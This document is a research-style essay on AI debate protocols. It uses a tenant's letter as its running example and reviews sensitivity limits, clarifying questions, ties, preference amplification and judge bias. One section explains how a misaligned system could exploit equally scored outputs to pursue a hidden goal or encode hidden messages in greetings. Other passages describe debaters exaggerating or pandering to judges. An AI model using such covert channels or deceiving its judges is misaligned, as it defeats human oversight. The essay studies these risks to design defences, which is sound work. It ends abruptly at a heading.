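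Bob only needs to understand how Alice's answers lead to her conclusion, so he doesn't need to know which papers she is wrong about. This is how the protocol deals with obfuscated arguments, since Bob can still pick a mistake by chance even if Alice hides it.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one error would flip the result. Bob then has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and the sensitivity is 50. Alice loses at step 2 under any reasonable limit.

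The formal name for this measure is fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each smaller claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. The weights have to satisfy one condition: for every set B of errors that would flip the conclusion, the weights of the claims in B add up to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every set B that flips the conclusion

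Bob then picks claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, so his chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of 3.9, while with 50, each gets a weight of 1, for a total of 50.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Errors needed to flip the result | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
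| 55 of 99 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

The last column matters when Alice has to split claims three times. If the sensitivity is 4 each time, Bob's chance of following a false claim to the judge is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. Running the debate 191 times would catch a false answer with 95% probability. Checking every branch would require the judge to assess 99³ = 970,299 claims.

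In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to each question individually. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays. Li and colleagues therefore expect their protocol to be easier to use in training.

### Does this answer the sceptics?

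It answers part of the objection about overlapping evidence. Bob's chance of catching Alice is at least 1/ρ for every set of errors that would flip the conclusion, whether the errors are scattered or all come from one bad assumption. But the judge has to recognise a false claim when she sees it. If she shares the bad assumption, she will approve every paper that relies on it, however many times Bob tries.

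The protocol also allows for parts that affect one another, because the combining rule doesn't have to be addition or a majority vote. A rule for letters could be that mentioning the law counts in a letter's favour only if the letter also sets a date. But everyone has to agree on the rule before the debate, and it has to give the right verdict whenever the smaller answers are right. Nobody has such a rule for letters, and a tenant may not realise that the date changes the effect of the last line until they've read both versions.

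Alice must also be able to answer the smaller claims herself. Irving lists this as a requirement for prover-estimator debate, and the newer protocol's guarantee for an honest Alice also depends on it. She can look up what the lease says about renewal, but she can't know whether this landlord will take offence, so the requirement fails for one of the things the tenant most needs to know.

### Close calls between good drafts

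Two competent drafts will often be close, and the sensitivity limit causes the most trouble in close cases. Suppose the tenant and the developer agree on nine equally important considerations, and the better draft is the one that wins on more of them. The friendly draft actually wins five to four. If Alice says so, an error on any one of those five would flip the verdict, so the sensitivity is 5. With a limit of 4, she loses even though everything she said is true.

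Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right. This is reasonable. If the judge might easily have scored one of the nine considerations differently, the five-to-four verdict is weak evidence about which letter the tenant should send, and a developer may not want to train on it. But the judge may have a real, slight preference for one letter, and a developer who leaves out the verdict would lose that information.

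The limit could also encourage Alice to exaggerate. Suppose she says that the friendly draft wins on six considerations, and one of those six claims is false. It would now take two errors to flip the verdict, so the sensitivity is 6/2 = 3 and she passes. If Bob picks one of the six and the judge rules on it directly, he has a 1 in 6 chance of finding the false one. So Alice wins five times out of six by overstating the lead, but always loses if she reports it accurately. If she instead says that the firm draft wins on six, two of the claims are false and Bob catches her a third of the time. Her best strategy is to back the right draft and exaggerate how much better it is.

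This doesn't contradict the theorems, which protect an honest Alice only if her argument is stable and catch an Alice only if her overall answer is wrong. Here the overall answer is right and the honest argument is unstable. For a letter, the damage may be small, because the user sees only the draft, not the argument for it. It would matter more if someone asked whether to resign and the assistant had learned to make a slight advantage sound decisive.

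The best reply is that Alice isn't restricted to these two drafts. If narrow wins don't count, she has a reason to write a letter that wins clearly, such as the polite one that asks for a visit by Friday and mentions the law at the end. Sometimes no such letter exists, and a user deciding whether to resign has no third option. In such cases the developer has to decide whether to treat the options as tied.

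No protocol can remove this problem while the judge gives only yes-or-no answers, because Li and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to all such protocols. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels and every final claim is different. A checker that is right at least 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, must then ask the judge at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, that is 52 questions. If every level is as close as 50 papers out of 99, the sensitivity is 50 and the minimum rises to 100,000.

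The bound assumes that the judge is a black box that only answers yes or no, but people can say more than that. A tenant might explain that they would accept a blunter letter if the landlord had ignored an earlier message. The debaters would learn from this how two considerations interact, and could apply it to many possible drafts. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could inspect human judgement like computer code, but they leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way would help.

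### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could start without AI debaters by writing eight versions of the landlord letter, one for each combination of firm or friendly tone, date or no date, and law or no law. One group of tenants would compare whole letters in all 28 possible pairs. Another would judge each feature separately, and the researchers would combine those judgements using a rule fixed in advance. If the combined judgements predicted the preferred letter in nearly every pair, the sceptics' objection would be weak for letters like these. If the predictions were often wrong, the researchers could try a rule that allowed for interactions between features and see whether it also worked for a letter to an employer or a neighbour.

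The next step would be to add debate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge and novices can't, so that the experts' verdicts serve as an answer key. Experienced housing advisers could supply those verdicts for difficult letters, working from the full file on each dispute. Novices would then judge the same letters either unaided, after an open debate that left them to weigh everything, or through a protocol that combined rulings on small claims. The researchers should also record how sensitive each argument was. The theorists would expect the protocol to do well whenever a stable argument exists, so failure on those cases would count against them. If it succeeded on them and very few pairs of letters had a stable argument, the mathematics would be right but of little use for this kind of help.

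Overlapping evidence needs a separate test, because advisers may share the novices' blind spots. The sceptics propose measuring how well AI agents predict linked events. For letters, researchers could use old disputes with records of when the repair happened, whether the landlord renewed the lease and whether he returned the deposit. Debaters would argue about the chance of each outcome and of all three together. If debate improved the separate forecasts but not the joint one, that would be strong evidence that debate fails at the recombination step.

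## What a debate should conclude when the request is unclear or neither option is better

The debate game has to end with a winner. If the judge sees no good reason to prefer either the firm or the friendly draft to the landlord, she must still pick one, and training then pushes the assistant towards it. She may be unable to decide because the request left out something important, because neither draft is better, or because many drafts would do equally well. Developers can change the rules to allow other verdicts, but a losing debater will try to exploit them.

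### When the request is unclear

The rules don't stop Alice from replying with a question instead of a draft, such as "Do you care more about getting the heating fixed this week or about staying on good terms with your landlord?" She could also offer two drafts. But if she asks a question, the judge has to compare it with Bob's finished letter, which looks more helpful.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary training has the same flaw. People who compare responses usually see only the assistant's next turn, so they may prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a clarifying question whose benefit they can't yet see. In their proposed method, each annotator answers the question and sees the assistant's next response before judging. A question ranks higher if it leads to the right answer for more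 annotators. On short factual questions with simulated users, this method improved the standard accuracy measure by 4% to 5% over ordinary comparisons.

A debate could delay the verdict in the same way. Alice would ask her question, get an answer from a real or simulated tenant, and write a letter, which the judge would compare with Bob's. The developer would repeat this with several tenants who might have sent the same request, so that Bob doesn't win through one lucky guess.

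M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a formula for what a question is worth:

V = E[value of the best output after hearing the answer] − value of the best output without asking

E is the average over the answers the user might give. For example, each of three draft letters could get a mark out of ten for how well it suits each of two kinds of tenant.

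| | Tenant who mostly wants speed | Tenant who mostly wants good relations |
|---|---|---|
| Firm draft | 9 | 3 |
| Friendly draft | 4 | 8 |
| Polite letter asking for a visit by Friday | 7 | 7 |

If the two kinds of tenant are equally likely, the best guess is the polite letter, which scores 7. Asking leads to the firm draft or the friendly draft equally often, for an average of 8.5, so it adds 1.5 points. If the tenant has mentioned a baby in the flat and is 90% likely to want speed, the firm draft already averages 8.4. Asking raises that to 8.9, a gain of only 0.5.

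Whether half a mark justifies an extra message depends on how much the user minds being asked. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, make this an explicit price:

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

Asking is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. Giving two versions is worthwhile if the gain exceeds β times the number of extra words. If each question loses the assistant 1 mark, it should ask the tenant it knows nothing about and write the firm draft for the tenant with the baby.

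Without training, models may not ask for clarification less often as the penalty for asking rises. On general-knowledge questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, going from 24% of the time with no penalty to 50% at the highest penalty. The newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, dropping from 34% to 22%. A small Gemma model that Berant and colleagues trained on this reward dropped from 55% to 18%.

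### Making needless questions lose

An assistant that learns to ask clarifying questions can easily ask too many. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, add 0.3 to the reward when the model asks about an ambiguous request and subtract 0.3 when it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear request. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus. On a set of financial questions, their trained model asked about 87.3% of ambiguous requests, but also about 26.0% of clear ones. The same base model, when prompted to choose whether to ask, did much worse and asked about clear requests more often than ambiguous ones.

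This reward needs labels for whether each request is ambiguous, and nobody has such labels for letters. A debate could instead let the opponent argue about whether the request is ambiguous. To defend her question, Alice would have to name two answers the tenant could plausibly give and show that they call for different letters. Bob could rebut her by quoting a message in which the tenant had already answered the question, by showing that both answers lead to the same letter, or by writing one letter that suits both kinds of tenant nearly as well as the tailored ones.

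The judge can check much of this by reading. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) uses a similar scale for questions about images. A question scores 0 if the reply wouldn't change the final answer, 0.5 if it would leave several plausible answers, and 1 if it would settle the matter. Bob would also have plenty of faults to point out. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained on examples of good questions about software tasks often asked about details that the task description already gave, and it used generic templates. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to correct both problems.

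Both debaters might decide to ask the user a question. Irving and colleagues let the two sides argue for the same thing, so the debate would be about which question is better. For a tenant writing to a landlord, "Has he ignored you before?" is easier to answer and more useful than "What tone would you like?", because the tenant may not know how the landlord will react to a particular tone.

Zhang, Knox and Choi resolve ties in favor of the direct answer, so a clarifying question has to improve the result to win. This discourages needless questions, but too strict a penalty can make the assistant guess. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) therefore applies a small penalty at first to a question that resolves nothing, and increases it as the user reveals more. With a growth factor of 2, the penalty is an eighth of its full size when three preferences are still unknown, and reaches full size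 once the assistant knows all three.

Good questions can reduce the work for users. M R and colleagues had 76 people describe a picture for an AI system to recreate, and let them stop answering questions at any time. With the trained assistant, people got closer matches while answering an average of 2.81 questions per picture, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one. The questions and answers were longer, but each round took about 440 seconds instead of 534. When the trained assistants could decide when to stop questioning simulated users, they stopped too early and missed details they could have recovered.

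These people had the picture in front of them throughout, so they always knew what they wanted. But a tenant may not know how much a quarrel would bother them until they see the firm draft. M R and colleagues acknowledge that more experiments are needed on preferences that change during a conversation. Showing such a user two drafts may work better than asking a question, because reacting to a letter is easier than describing one. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) adds that the same request can be ambiguous for one user and clear for another, so a judge who finds a request clear may be wrong about the person who sent it.

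Researchers could test a debate protocol by collecting complete requests from real tenants for letters to their landlords and deleting one detail from each. If the deleted detail is that the landlord has ignored two messages, the assistant should ask a question before writing, but if it is the colour of the boiler, the assistant should write the letter without asking. The tenants who wrote the requests would judge the letters, and the assistant would be penalised for each question it asked. If debate works, it should produce better letters than training without an opponent does, for the same number of questions.

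### Too dissimilar to compare

Sometimes a user has answered every question and still can't choose. Irving and colleagues allow for this by letting a debater argue that a question has no confident answer. In their example debate about where to go on holiday, one debater, Alice, could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. The judge should reward her only if she can defend this claim, since otherwise a debater could win any debate by claiming not to know.

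To defeat Alice, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. An advantage of Alaska offsets his if the judge can't weigh the two against each other. For example, if Bob mentions the warm sea, Alice can mention the glaciers, and Bob has made no progress if the judge can't weigh the two. If he says instead that the traveller can afford Bali but not Alaska, Alice will struggle to find anything that offsets it.

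A debater can also claim that the answer is unknown because the debate is too short to settle it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 moves about who would win a board game. Alice can claim that the game would last too long to settle, then play to delay the result while Bob tries to win quickly. If he wins within 100 moves, he has disproved her claim. A longer debate could settle the game, but it wouldn't help someone choose between a vacation near glaciers and one by a warm sea.

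Irving and colleagues warn that developers can only partly measure whether debaters say they don't know as often as they should. Developers would notice if debaters said it so often that debate became useless. They might not notice if a debater called one option better when neither was, and its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

The rule is also unclear about small advantages. Suppose Bob adds that the hotel in Bali includes breakfast and the one in Alaska doesn't. Alice may have no new point to make in reply, but it would be strange for breakfast to settle the choice when comparing the sea with the glaciers had not.

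### The argument from small improvements

Philosophers use small advantages like this to show that two options can be incomparable without being equally good. If two options are exactly equal, any improvement to one should make it better than the other. But people often remain undecided after a small improvement, which suggests that the options were not equal. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) gives the example of a life as an artist and a life as a banker. A slightly larger studio makes the artist's life better than it was, but not necessarily better than the banker's. The paper lists Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang among the philosophers who have argued that lives can be incomparable in this way.

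The same test works on the landlord drafts. Say the tenant can't choose between the firm and friendly drafts, and the assistant then fixes a clumsy sentence in the friendly one, which the tenant considers an improvement. If the original drafts were equal, the tenant should now choose the friendly one. If the tenant still can't choose, the original drafts were incomparable, at least for this tenant.

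A reward model can't represent this, because it gives each letter a single score. The corrected friendly draft has to score higher than the original, so the firm draft can't tie with both. The error is small here, but forced choices can also make the tenant look confused. Suppose they pick the friendly draft over the firm one on Monday, and the firm one over the corrected friendly one on Tuesday. Since they also prefer the corrected draft to the original, their choices form a circle. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that alignment data has this problem in general, because forcing people to state a preference between incomparable options can make a fully rational person look less than rational.

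Not everyone accepts that options can be incomparable. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* describes two lotteries over the lives of two people. In the first, a coin toss makes both of them artists, with slightly improved lives, or both of them bankers. In the second, the coin decides which of them becomes an artist and which a banker. Each person has slightly better prospects in the first lottery, which suggests that it is better. But if the two careers are incomparable, no result of the first lottery is better than any result of the second, which suggests that it isn't. The paper resolves this conflict by rejecting incomparability.

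If that is right, a tenant who can't choose is unsure about a ranking that does exist, and a developer has more reason to hope that further debate could uncover it. But the tenant still can't give the ranking today, so a forced verdict would be a guess on either theory.

### How often people decline to choose

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models on a much harder choice: which of two patients should receive a single kidney. Each case described the patients by their age, how much they drank and how many dependants they had. Nine of the 14 cases varied one feature, and five involved a tradeoff. People went against the majority in 17.31% of their choices, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% for eight language models.

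Those figures measure disagreement between people, not indecision in one person. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. People used it in most kinds of case, but the models rarely did. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Researchers trained four small open models on the decisions of 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 cases in which they could pick a patient or flip a coin. Before training, the models never chose the coin. Afterwards they did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

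These models are old, and people may avoid choosing who gets a kidney because they don't want the responsibility, a motive that hardly applies to choosing between drafts of a letter. The result still suggests checking which debates an AI judge calls ties, as well as how many, because a judge might declare a tie in 10% of debates, as people do, but pick the wrong debates.

A coin flip also doesn't show why someone is undecided. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that data on people's choices rarely separates incomparable options from equal ones or from uncertainty. An "incomparable" button would help only if people could reliably tell the three cases apart. The small-improvement test avoids this problem because the judge only has to say whether a corrected draft is now better than the other.

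### Forced choices, ties and graded scores

A debater's behaviour depends on whether a narrow loss scores better than a heavy one. Irving and colleagues compare debate with Go, where a player who is behind may start a risky fight because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A debater could take a similar risk by making a misleading claim. They suggest letting the judge give one debater any score from −1 to 1 and the other the opposite score.

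Suppose Alice is defending the slightly weaker draft. If she argues honestly, the judge will score her −0.1. She could instead misstate the law. Three times in ten, this fools the judge and she scores 0.2. The other seven times, Bob exposes her and she scores −0.8. The table shows her average payoff under three rules, counting any score between −0.25 and 0.25 as a tie.

| Payoff rule | Honest argument | Misstating the law |
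|---|---|---|
| Win (1) or lose (−1) | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Win, tie (0) or lose | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Graded score | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Debaters gain from lying only when the judge is forced to choose one draft. A graded score also records that one draft was slightly better, which a tie does not. But a score is harder for the judge to give, and Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask people for one. If the drafts can't be compared, a judge who gives a zero will also seem to be calling them equal.

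Ties suit incomparable drafts better, though allowing them can make rankings less accurate. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) simulated people who ranked options and could declare two tied if they were close in value. With the widest definition of a tie, about 37% of sessions contained at least one, and one measure of ranking accuracy fell by about a fifth. That loss is tolerable if the alternative is training on invented preferences.

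A losing debater can also argue for a tie because she would rather get 0 than −1. Requiring her to defend the tie against Bob's objections reduces this. Some formal protocols are harsher on close cases. In the one by Li and colleagues, a debater loses if her argument is too sensitive to small errors. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe prover-estimator debate, which instead returns no answer when small errors could change the conclusion. They consider that safe for the research assistant they have in mind, and they exclude questions involving value judgements from its work. Excluding such questions when training a model to help with letters would leave few training examples.

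When a debate ends in a defended tie, a practical rule would be to send the user both drafts and explain the tradeoff. Training could then reward the assistant for explaining the tradeoff accurately, without rewarding either draft over the other. Debaters can argue about whether the explanation is accurate.

Researchers could test such a rule on three sets of paired drafts that tenants have compared. In the first set, one draft is clearly better, such as a letter with the right statute paired with the same letter with the wrong one, and a good protocol would name the winner. The second set contains near-identical letters, where a good protocol would let any real improvement to one letter break the tie. The third contains pairs that tenants can't rank even after a small improvement to one draft, and there the protocol should keep declaring ties. If debaters often won ties in the first set,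 they would be using the rule to avoid losing.

### When many outputs are equally acceptable

When two drafts are equally good, picking one at random is harmless, but picking in a pattern can cause harm. Suppose tenants often ask where to get free legal advice, and twenty services are equally good. Recommending any one of them is fine, so an opponent in a single debate has nothing to object to. But if the assistant recommends the same service to a million tenants, it gives that service enormous influence that no judge approved.

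Researchers use the term "free parameters" for choices like this, which the request and the reward leave open. When many outputs have nearly the highest score, a system can choose among them to serve a second goal while its average reward hardly changes. A misaligned system could do this deliberately, for example by writing code that works but makes a later attack easier.

The choices could also carry hidden messages. If a letter can open with any of eight equally good greetings, the choice of greeting can encode three bits, because 2³ = 8. A hundred such letters could carry 300 bits.

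Buhl and colleagues identify this as a gap in their proposal. They would use debate to check an AI system's research papers for false claims, but doubt that this would catch errors that look harmless individually but cause harm together. Debating each of the system's actions as well would help somewhat. They point to "unexploitable search", which some of them have been developing, as a possible solution.

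Ordinary debate can handle part of the problem. If research advice leaves out a flaw in an experiment, an opponent can point out the flaw, and the judge should prefer advice that mentions it, because the two pieces of advice were never equally good. Ordinary debate can't resolve choices that the judge would still consider equal after hearing every objection, or detect patterns that appear only across many conversations.

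The proposed solution is another zero-sum game, meant to make the assistant vary its choices so that no hidden goal can control them. Before Alice answers, Bob secretly picks a test that marks some outputs as bad. Alice wins if her output passes. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that passes and scores about as well. Alice doesn't know the test, so if her choices are predictable, Bob can pick one she is likely to fail.

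In the legal advice example, Bob's test could mark a single service as bad. If Alice recommends one service 60% of the time, he can target that service and win 60% of the games. If she recommends all twenty services equally often, he wins only 5%, whichever he targets. With unlimited computing power and a reward that only marks outputs as good enough or not, Alice chooses evenly among all the good enough outputs at equilibrium.

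An even choice limits the influence of a hidden goal but doesn't remove it. The researchers assume that for every harmful output with a high reward, there is a similar harmless one. At least half of Alice's outputs would then be harmless, which is a weak guarantee for computer code. Critics object that the game could make a well-behaved system worse by pushing it to produce harmful outputs up to half the time. They would rather penalise the system for departing from what a careful person would have written. That would favour human-like answers directly, but it needs human work to compare against and could limit a more capable system to human level.

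Relying on randomness is also a problem for everyday help because a reward can give two letters the same score even though the user would clearly prefer one of them, as the three-line rubric did with the letter that included the history of the boiler. Choosing between them with equal probability would send some tenants the bloated version. The developer should first let debaters find every difference that matters to the user, and randomise only between options that are still tied.

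The researchers say it isn't clear whether the game works when computing power and data are limited, and they want more theory as well as experiments. The game's ideal result is the same as that of an older method, which rewards a system for varying its outputs. A system can exploit the older method by varying trivial things, such as variable names in its code, while keeping a harmful pattern. The hope is that Bob's tests would target differences that matter, but evidence from training is needed to confirm this.

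They suggest red-teaming, in which one group builds a system with a hidden goal and another tries to stop it. In the legal advice example, the first group could train an assistant to favour one service without lowering its reward. With twenty equally good services and 1,000 requests, each should get about 50 recommendations. If the favoured service got 300 before the game and about 50 after, with no loss in the quality of the advice, the game would have worked on that goal. The harder test would be a goal the second group didn't know about, such as a message hidden in the greetings.

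## Whether the judge's tastes become what the assistant is trained to satisfy

An assistant may favour one acceptable draft over another simply because the people who judged its drafts shared a taste, even if it has no hidden goal. Suppose half of all tenants would rather send the firm message about the heating and half the friendly one, but judges pick the firm one 60% of the time because some of them once had a bad landlord and others like blunt prose. Each verdict is reasonable on its own, but the trained assistant will write the firm draft almost every time.

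### How a 60% vote becomes a 98% habit

Training first turns the verdicts into scores. A Bradley-Terry reward model has to reproduce the judges' 60:40 split, so it learns this gap between the two drafts:

r_firm − r_friendly = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The assistant then trains on the scores. Developers usually also penalise it for drifting away from the model they started with, and β is the weight of that penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the result of ideal training under this rule. For the two drafts it comes to:

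odds of the firm draft after training = odds before training × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

If the assistant was equally likely to write either draft at the start and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it writes the firm draft 98.3% of the time. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, and lower values make the effect stronger. At 0.01, the exponent is 100 and the assistant almost never writes the friendly draft.

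| Judges who pick the firm draft | How often the trained assistant writes it (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 69% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 99.9999% |

The result also depends on how often the assistant wrote each draft before training. An assistant that started out writing the friendly draft 90% of the time would end up writing the firm one 86.5% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes an extreme case in which the starting model already prefers one response 99% to 1%. Training can then discard the minority's view altogether, which the paper calls preference collapse.

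Tenants are evenly split, so an assistant that knows nothing about them suits half of them whatever it writes, and the judges' taste determines which half. If 70% of tenants wanted the friendly draft, training with the same judges would produce an assistant that suited only 31% of them, while one that always wrote the friendly draft would suit 70%.

Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy called Soft Preference Learning, which lets the developer control the variety of outputs separately from the drift. At one setting, the assistant writes the firm draft 60% of the time, matching the judges' preferences. This is less lopsided, but the judges still set the proportions, and the assistant still suits only half of tenants.

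Exaggerating the majority view is sometimes useful. Raters disagree 37% of the time in the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected for Anthropic, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. If 60% of judges notice that a draft cites the wrong statute and 40% miss it, a developer wants an assistant that nearly always avoids the mistake. But a difference in taste can produce the same 60:40 split, so a developer can't tell from the scores alone whether training is removing an error or spreading a taste.

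Some of the 60% may not reflect a taste at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often rate responses without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that a rater's standards may also shift with working conditions. Raters also differ in how much of the rating scale they use. A reward model trained on their pooled ratings fits an average rater who matches no actual person (*PEBS*, 2026), so an assistant could learn to satisfy a taste that none of its judges has.

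### When the judge is also the user

Having tenants judge drafts of their own letters would remove the mismatch in taste, but it could worsen another bias, the preference for responses that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studied factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

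They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Training or selecting on these scores thus strengthens whichever tendency they already favour.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person shares the mistake. For example, a tenant with a false belief about repair law might reward the draft letter that repeats it, while a hired rater might catch the error but judge the letters by her own taste. Debate is attractive here because an opponent could quote the statute to the tenant and leave the choice of tone to the tenant.

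### What the debate has to contain

Now suppose hired judges read a debate before choosing. If the debaters argue about landlords in general, such as whether deadlines get faster replies, they may change how many judges prefer the firm draft, but by the same amount for every tenant. If they quote a tenant's own messages, they can move the judges in different directions for different tenants. One tenant may have mentioned a baby in the flat, and another that the landlord is an old family friend.

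The table uses invented figures for the judges and β = 0.1. Half of the tenants want speed and half want good relations.

| Subject of the debate | Judges picking firm, for a tenant who wants speed | Judges picking firm, for a tenant who wants good relations | Tenants who get the draft that suits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Landlords in general | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| This tenant's own messages | 80% | 30% | Nearly 100% |

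In the last row, the judges still slightly prefer firm drafts, but this preference no longer decides which draft wins. Amplification now helps the tenants, since the trained assistant writes the firm draft almost every time for the first kind of tenant and 0.02% of the time for the second.

This requires the assistant to have the same information as the debaters when it writes. If the debaters learned about the baby from a file the assistant will never read, the assistant can't adjust its letter. Many conversations will also contain no useful remark. If a third of tenants reveal what they want, the assistant can suit all of them and half of the rest, or two thirds in total. Tenants who don't reveal what they want get whichever draft the judges like, unless the assistant asks them a question first.

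### Debaters who know what the judge is like

A debater with no remark to quote can still try to appeal to the judge's outlook. To test whether models do this, Carro and colleagues had each one read about a judge who disagreed with it and then choose a side. They began with 250 questions about moral scenarios and 50 about contested opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model was inconsistent, leaving 145 of the 300.

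In one case, a model that put duty above retribution read that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Models often switched sides after reading such descriptions, but rarely did without them. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, so the prospect of an opponent didn't reliably discourage pandering.

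The debaters tried to please the judge described to them, but the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to stay objective and didn't take on that character. The experiment therefore shows what debaters attempt when they have a description of the judge, but not whether it works. In training, debaters wouldn't need a description, because they would gradually learn what the judge likes from winning and losing.

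Haiku tended to reach the same verdict on a question regardless of who was arguing. The third column below gives the average share of verdicts that went to the more common answer. The last column gives the share we would expect if the judge tossed a coin each time, which is above 50% because small samples rarely split evenly.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Share for the more common answer | Share expected from coin tosses |
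|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues read this consistency as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. That is plausible, but they never measured those beliefs. A judge with no prior view would also be consistent if one side had much better arguments, and some of the questions are lopsided, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. The consultancy figure is stronger evidence for their reading, because each side had an unopposed advocate about half the time. A judge who believed whoever was speaking would have scored about 50%.

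If prior beliefs do explain the consistency, they are a problem for training. When a reward model averages many verdicts, random errors partly cancel out, but a preference that persists across a dozen different debates will remain.

Haiku also favoured whoever spoke second. In sequential debates, the second debater reads the first one's argument before replying and has the last word. The second debater won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six model pairings. Simultaneous debates remove this advantage because neither debater sees the other's argument for that round before writing its own.

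The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they believed. But when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had made for and against its belief, it rated those against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that insincere arguments may be more elaborate, as people's lies often are, and that judges may mistake this for quality. If so, telling judges to reward the better-argued case could favour a debater that doesn't believe its own side.

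### Judges under rhetorical pressure

Two studies from October 2026 tested human judges on questions with known answers, so they can show whether debate moves people towards the truth, but not how it affects their tastes.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers produced 68 debates from four stories. In 64 of them, one debater used a rhetorical trick: technical jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or wording meant to anchor the judge on an early claim. The debater using the trick was right in half of these debates.

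The tricks moved verdicts towards whoever used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average attempt would probably have less effect. Only 30% of people correctly identified the debater using the trick. They sided with that debater 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

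A shift of this size matters because training amplifies it. Legal jargon comes more naturally to the debater for the firm draft, which cites the law. If jargon moved an evenly split panel 8.6 points toward that draft, the trained assistant would write the firm draft 97% of the time under the earlier assumptions. The researchers can see that the jargon led people to the wrong suspect in a detective story, but in a debate about tone the same shift would look like a preference for firm letters.

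Speaking order also had a large effect on people, but in the opposite direction from its effect on Haiku. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A developer who tests the rules on an AI judge might therefore correct for the wrong bias before using them with people. Running each debate in both orders would help with either bias.

Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits the idea that judges do better when they have something to check, though it doesn't prove that attention to evidence made them more accurate. In a dispute over whether a greeting sounds warm, judges have very little to check.

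### Judges who arrive with a belief

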